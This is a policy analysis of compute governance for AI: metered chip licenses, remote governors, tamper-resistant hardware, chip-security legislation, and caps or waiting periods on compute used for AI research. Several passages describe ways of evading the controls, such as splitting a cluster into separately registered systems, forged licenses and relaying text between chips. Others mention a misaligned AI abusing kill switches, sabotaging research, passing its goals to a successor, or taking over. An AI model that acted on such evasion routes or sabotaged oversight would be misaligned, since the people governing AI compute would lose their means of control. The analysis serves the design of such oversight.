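A metered license lets a chip perform a set number of operations, after which the chip must stop or slow down until it receives a new license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls this offline licensing, because staff can carry the license to the chip on a storage device if the data center has no internet connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version from the research organization RAND in which a chip with an expired license drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later.

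A central server could use these licenses to limit the rate of a whole system:

maximum average rate = operations licensed to the system ÷ time until the next licenses

To hold a system to 10^20 FLOP/s with hourly licenses, the server would license 3.6×10^23 operations an hour, enough to run 100,000 H100s at full speed. An operator with a million H100s could use up the same allowance in six minutes and then wait for the next one. One-minute licenses would shorten the burst to six seconds, but 100,000 chips, each requesting its own license, would then send the server about 1,700 requests per second. Unused licenses would also have to expire, or the operator could save them for a longer burst.

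The server can enforce the cap only if it has an accurate record of which chips belong to the same system. An operator who registered one project as ten systems would receive ten allowances.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimates that firmware updates could bring such licensing to existing chips within a year. It rates the firmware version's tamper resistance as low and warns that operators might forge licenses. Firmware licensing would therefore be a reasonable first step for companies that mostly intend to comply, but a poor basis for an agreement between rivals.

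### Aguirre's remote governor

*Keep the Future Human* combines metered licenses with several other controls under a "governor", an organization that can grant or refuse a chip permission to compute. By default, the governor would be the company that sold the chip.

1. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that nobody can read. The chip signs its messages with the key, so the governor knows which chip sent them.
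2. The governor checks the chip's location by timing its signed replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away.
3. The chip connects only to other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of the cluster. Alternatively, each pair of chips needs the governor's permission to communicate.
4. If a cluster with fast connections can perform 10^18 FLOP/s, its chips regularly report their activity and ask to do more computation.
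5. The governor licenses a further amount of computation. If it withholds the next license, the model stops.

The 10^18 threshold in the essay's appendixes is a hundredth of the rate cap, so the governor would be monitoring a cluster long before it could reach the cap.

A list of approved connections would not be enough to enforce Aguirre's separate speed limit, because a handful of chips can already run one copy of a model faster than human thought. He also mentions "more sophisticated means" but does not describe them. A license for a fixed number of tokens per minute would limit a model's total output, but it would slow individual copies only if the hardware could distinguish between sessions.

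Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, and points out that Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious, rating on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and connection limits built into chips as "speculative". Both assessments may be right, since a first version for cooperative companies could omit much of the protection needed against a determined cheat.

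#### Connection limits and teams of agents

Connection limits are better suited to stopping large training runs than teams of agents, because agents exchange little data. One proposal, which arose from a US government request for comments, would limit a chip's communication outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte per second. At the inference cap, 12,500 groups of eight H100s running the 100-billion-parameter model would each send an average of 0.2 megabytes of text per second, one five-thousandth of the proposed limit.

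Cutting off all communication would stop the agents from working together, but it would also stop customers from sending questions and receiving answers. An ordinary computer could pass text between two groups of chips that are not allowed to connect directly. Approved lists therefore cannot be the main control on large teams of agents. A central license server could cover those teams if someone had correctly identified the chips involved.

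Connection limits are becoming less effective for training too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites work at Google DeepMind in which distributed training reached similar results with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

### Tamper-resistant hardware

Hardware controls would put the counting and the license check in the chip or in a sealed package around it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs.

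| Design | How it limits computation | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted performance counters | New logic compares the chip's existing counters with a licensed maximum | Cheapest, because the H100 already has the counters | Engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of small circuits each disable part of the chip when its allowance runs out | An attacker has to defeat many separate circuits | The circuits are physically exposed across the chip |
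| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) | A second processor in a sealed enclosure monitors the AI chip's instructions and data | One well-protected boundary, and rules that can change | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |

The off-switches would take up little of the chip. Each circuit in the design by Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls, needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes that budget as tight once designers add protection against physical attacks.

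FlexHEGs come closest to solving the problem of the single chip. In Petrie and colleagues' proposal, each secure processor attaches a "receipt" to its results that records how much computation produced them. The next processor adds its own share and passes the receipt on, so an auditor can add up all the computation behind a trained model without counting anything twice. This is close to a hardware version of Aguirre's compute causal graph. The receipts are designed for totals, so they would need reliable timestamps to enforce a rate cap. They would also have to stay linked to an agent's answer when it leaves the secure hardware as plain text and returns as another agent's prompt.

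If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure. They think a high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve.

#### How far development has come

In September 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described flexHEGs as conceptual and not yet available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no working prototype of on-chip controls. It also cites a report by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That report estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such controls, and that wide deployment would take another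 four years.

At that pace, the controls would be widespread after five and a half to eight years. If AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, a cap that stayed at 10^20 FLOP/s would by then allow about 150 to 1,500 times as much work as today. A government that wanted to enforce a rate cap through hardware would have to order the controls well before the need became obvious, and choose a design that allowed the limit to be lowered later.

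### Chip-security legislation

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill on chip controls, deals with the location of chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as inspections, company attestations, or signals that show where a chip is. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing.

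The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on chips that companies export or transfer abroad (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic inspection alone would satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The same objection would apply to inspections under a rate cap.

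Congress may pass some of this soon. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a December 3 Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the package would include three export-control bills, the most prominent of which would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The package's text was not yet out on December 4, so the fate of the Chip Security Act was uncertain.

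None of these measures limits how fast a chip runs. A requirement for signed location signals would still be a step toward Aguirre's governor, because chip makers would have to build and maintain a secure channel to chips they had already sold. But the March text covers chips abroad, and a rate cap would also have to cover chips in the American data centers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Chips already sold

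New hardware controls would not affect existing chips. Aguirre would start with firmware updates and build stronger controls into later generations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also suggests fitting secure modules to chips already in use. An operator could refuse the update or the module. A chip maker could respond by ending software support, and a government could make it illegal to run a large cluster without the update, but inspectors would still have to visit.

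If annual sales of computing capacity keep growing 2.5-fold each year, chips made before a new requirement would account for less than 3% of the world's computing power after four years. But OpenAI's existing chips could still run one system far above the cap until they wore out. Inspectors would therefore have to count clusters of old chips in person for years after new chips had built-in controls.

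### Security risks

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) warns that criminals or even a misaligned AI system could use a mechanism for switching off chips remotely to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and possibly endangering lives. The paper calls such controls highly speculative and says they may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against kill switches in August 2025, saying they would be a gift to hackers.

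Failures could be as damaging as attacks. If chips stop whenever they miss a renewal, a fault at the license server could shut down every service that depends on them, but if they keep running, an operator can escape the limit by blocking the connection. RAND's fallback to 1% performance is a compromise that would leave 100,000 H100s with a combined peak of 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for some essential services. Longer licenses would also give engineers more time to repair a fault, but would allow longer bursts.

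The controls do not have to be unbreakable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that breaking them should cost companies more than complying, and that an attack by a government should leave traces that inspectors can find. Altering 100,000 chips one at a time would be impractical, because at one chip an hour, day and night, it would take more than 11 years. A flaw that software can exploit on every chip at once is a much greater danger, as NVIDIA's experience with mining suggests, and so is a weakness planted during manufacturing.

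### Surveillance and state power

Aguirre expects objections about privacy and replies that the rules would affect only a few large companies, that the governor would receive activity reports without seeing data or models, and that outsiders could inspect the reporting software. The threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s equals the output of about 1,000 H100s, far more than a private person owns. Sastry and colleagues recommend a similar exemption for small-scale and non-AI computing.

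The exemption would shrink if the agency lowered the cap to offset efficiency gains. If those gains were 3.2-fold a year, the cap would fall to 300 H100s after five years. A governor's threshold at a hundredth of the cap would then be three H100s, which many university laboratories could exceed. Aguirre could keep the threshold closer to the cap, but that would give less warning.

Control over computing would also give a government great power over companies and critics. Aguirre concedes that within a country his plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He considers this safer than a merger between governments and the companies that build the most powerful AI. This argument is more convincing to people who expect such a merger than to people who want neither outcome.

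His better safeguard is to divide the power to issue licenses, which could require signatures from several governors. If any three of five can issue a license, two corrupt governors cannot approve a forbidden project, and two hostile ones cannot shut down a lawful project. If all five have to agree, each has a veto, and Sastry and colleagues warn that vetoes can concentrate enormous power and block useful progress. They compare shared control to the locks on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorized person to open.

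Foreign governments have the most reason to object, because another country could turn off their data centers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, which the company denied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this political problem harder than the technical one and notes that nobody has designed a system of shared control in detail. Until someone does, countries that can make their own chips will have a strong reason to do so, and each one that succeeds will weaken the control over supply that Aguirre's plan depends on.

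## Capping all inference or only inference used for AI research

Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to every AI system, whether it is a chatbot that helps students or a team of agents designing the next model. In 2026, several writers proposed restricting computation by purpose instead, with tight limits on AI research and few or none on serving customers.

Both ideas came up that autumn around The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that several speakers wanted to limit how intelligent future systems may become but gave few details. The possible methods Newton lists include limits on a system's computation and on how many copies of itself it may run, which resemble a rate cap. They also include restrictions on using the best models for AI research. Newton adds that nobody yet has the means to enforce such limits.

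### Limiting the share of computing used for research

In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed requiring each leading AI company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for research that makes models more capable. Raising the customer minimum to 100% would amount to a pause because the company could not train new models, though its staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

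The publication rule spares auditors from having to judge whether research counts as safety or capabilities work. That is difficult because much research advances both, and a company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. If the company had to publish its code and results, it would pay the full cost of any capabilities research done on this share, while its competitors would also benefit. But researchers might then avoid testing safety methods on the company's production code, since publication would reveal it. Lifland and colleagues would start with a minimum of about 5%, allow some exceptions for sensitive code, and raise the minimum once the rules seemed to work.

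Serving customers can also improve a company's models, because customers' conversations are useful training data. The August proposal would therefore ban companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from others.

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler rule, which caps capabilities research. They illustrate it with a company that moves most of its research computing to other uses.

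| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that the company later trains on also counts as capabilities work, which brings the research totals to 66% and 20%.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that year to put a more lasting policy in place.

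The AI Futures Project bases forecasts of this kind on its AI Futures Model, a simulation of how computing power, human researchers and AI labor combine to produce better AI. To test the August proposal, Lifland and colleagues assumed that capabilities research received its 5% and that published safety research advanced capabilities as much as another 5% would.

A much simpler formula shows why research computing has such a large effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which researchers supply ideas and computing power tests them:

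software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research from 64% of a company's computing power to 15% reduces the computing power for research by a factor of 4.3. If the amount of labor stayed the same, software would improve at about 52% of its former speed. If AI agents did all the labor and their number fell in proportion to the computing power for research, the speed would drop to 23%.

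Tadepalli applies this model to a finding by METR, which attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Faster researchers need more experiments, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research computing at the same time. Accounting for that expansion reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, which Tadepalli takes as a reason to restrict research computing.

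A cap set as a percentage of a company's computing power allows more computation as the company grows. If that computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, 15% of it would equal 64% of the original amount after about 19 months. OpenAI has an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a 15% share is already 255,000, two and a half times what Aguirre would allow a single system. Many improvements to algorithms also need little computation, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that compute caps alone are unlikely to stop algorithmic progress.

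Lifland and colleagues also point out that a constant percentage provides most of its extra time early, while AI systems are still relatively weak. They would rather have the time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems could help more with safety research.

### Waiting periods and deployment lags

A government could also restrict which models a company uses for research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but calls for a "speed limit" on self-improvement. Under this proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help build its successors, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

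Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, while a future model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. The waiting period is an attempt to draw a line between the two.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company could extend it over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this grossly inadequate. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level, which he considers optimistic, and six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

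Two papers use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay: *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
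| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that the waits have a limited effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock estimate that this proposal would not provide that much time.

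Delaying a training run does even less, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could cause a sudden jump when training resumes.

The estimates come from one organization and its model, so they are not independent. Lifland describes the assumptions behind the 60- to 90-day estimate as generous. Under those assumptions, the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models.

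The August proposals included a much longer wait, under which companies could not use a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Lifland and colleagues expect this rule to slow progress less than their minimum shares at first and more later. It would probably let the public use new models before the company's own AI researchers could. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to its successor. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, because it would have little effect if they are right.

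Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, weigh these rules against a cap on the research share. A lag lets the permitted models improve over time, while a freeze permanently bars models above a chosen level of ability from AI research. They consider caps about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but say they could easily change their minds. If politics were no obstacle, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more long-term benefits. Otherwise, they would support whichever was easier to pass.

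A waiting period needs much of the same auditing as a cap. Lifland adds that inspectors would have to check that the company is not using its own public service or a competitor's for research.

### The draft international agreement

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP. It would treat inference separately, letting companies keep running existing models at monitored sites. The agreement would make exceptions for specialized AI, such as the software in self-driving cars.

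It would also prohibit some research. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so without a research ban the training limits would permit more capable models every year. A lab that used even ten agents to design better training algorithms would presumably break the ban, while a company could serve any number of customers with an existing model.

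This approach depends on acting before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If an existing model could cause a catastrophe when run, or do a substantial part of AI research itself, MIRI's researchers think governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures. METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that AI may already be close to doing a substantial part of AI research.

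AI systems that do research would also make the research ban harder to enforce. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would need access to agents' logs to find out what a million agents were working on.

### Counting operations or judging purpose

With a cap on all inference, inspectors don't need to know why someone is running a system, so a company can't escape the limit by describing its research as customer service. The cap also limits dangers unrelated to AI research, such as a huge team of AI agents attacking computer networks.

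How much a cap would restrict useful services depends on what counts as one system. If the cap applied only to connected work, it would mainly restrict large projects whose agents share results, such as a drug company's search for new medicines using several hundred thousand agents.

A cap only on inference used for AI research would spare the drug company, but someone would have to classify the work. Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but argue that the exact boundary matters little if a company cannot make large capability gains with the computing it labels as something else. That condition is hard to meet because, for example, software that makes a chatbot cheaper to run also makes research agents cheaper to run.

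The category "outside customer" is also imperfect. Two AI companies could buy research from each other's agents, and each would record the work it did for the other as customer service. A rule against buying AI-generated data would stop part of this trade, but auditors would also have to check whether ideas and code were being traded.

For strategic reasons, governments may prefer to cap only the inference used for AI research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which it can use to run more AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military. A cap on all inference would restrict any very large team of these workers, while a cap on research inference would not affect them.

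Computing freed by capping AI research could go to safety research instead of customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking computing for extra safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Cutting capabilities research also delays better services, so taking the computing from customers loses less value when those future services would be valuable enough. In a case where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, shifting computing from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research reduced it by at most one more percentage point. The 75% is an assumption, so the result is an argument about priorities more than a forecast.

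Limits on research can also be paired with restraints on deployment. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines several layers of restrictions on research computing with a tax on AI deployment that varies with the AI's capability. The tax would discourage running very large numbers of agents without capping the number.

A limit on research seems better suited than a uniform cap of 10^20 FLOP/s to Aguirre's main aim of preventing runaway self-improvement, because it covers all of a company's research together, however many systems the company divides it into. But the AI Futures Project's research shares and Amodei's waiting period do not limit how many agents companies deploy, so they would not address Aguirre's worry that people will be unable to follow what large AI systems do. A government could adopt both kinds of limit.

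### A million research agents and a million customer agents

Suppose a lab with OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents wants to run a million research agents that share their results. Another company rents out a million agents to thousands of separate customers. Both use leading models, and a GB300 runs one to five agents on these models, so each company needs 200,000 to a million GB300s.

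| Rule | Research agents | Customer agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s peak rate for each connected system | 5 to 25 times over the limit | Each customer's agents count separately |
| 10^20 FLOP/s peak rate for each operator | 5 to 25 times over the limit | 5 to 25 times over the limit |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About 100,000 to 500,000 agents allowed | No limit |
| Nine-month lag | No limit on number, but only older models | No limit |
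| MIRI's draft agreement | Prohibited | Allowed with existing models at monitored sites |

If the uniform cap applied to the achieved rate at 10% utilization, the lab's agents would use between 0.5 and 2.5 times the limit, so the lab might not have to change anything. Under a peak-rate cap, the lab could split the agents into as many as 25 teams that did not share results. This would slow the research if the teams repeated each other's work, but all million agents could keep running.

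The 15% cap would not allow that, because it applies to all the teams combined. The figure of 100,000 to 500,000 agents also leaves no computing for experiments or for training new models, so in practice the lab would have to run fewer. But a lab that used a more efficient model could keep all its agents. At 57.5 agents per chip, the rate a GB300 achieved with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million agents would need about 17,000 chips, roughly a sixth of the lab's research allowance.

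The firm with customers could grow under the 15% cap. If it had as much computing as the lab and raised the share used for customers from 19% to 51%, as in Larsen and Dean's example, the number of agents it runs for customers could rise from about 130,000–650,000 to 350,000–1.7 million.

But if one customer rented all million agents for a single project, a uniform cap on connected work would treat them exactly like the lab's research agents. A limit on AI research would still not apply if the customer were using them to design medicines or break into banks. If the customer were training a rival AI model, the limit would apply only if auditors counted the work as the customer's own research. The firm renting out the agents might not know what they were being used for.
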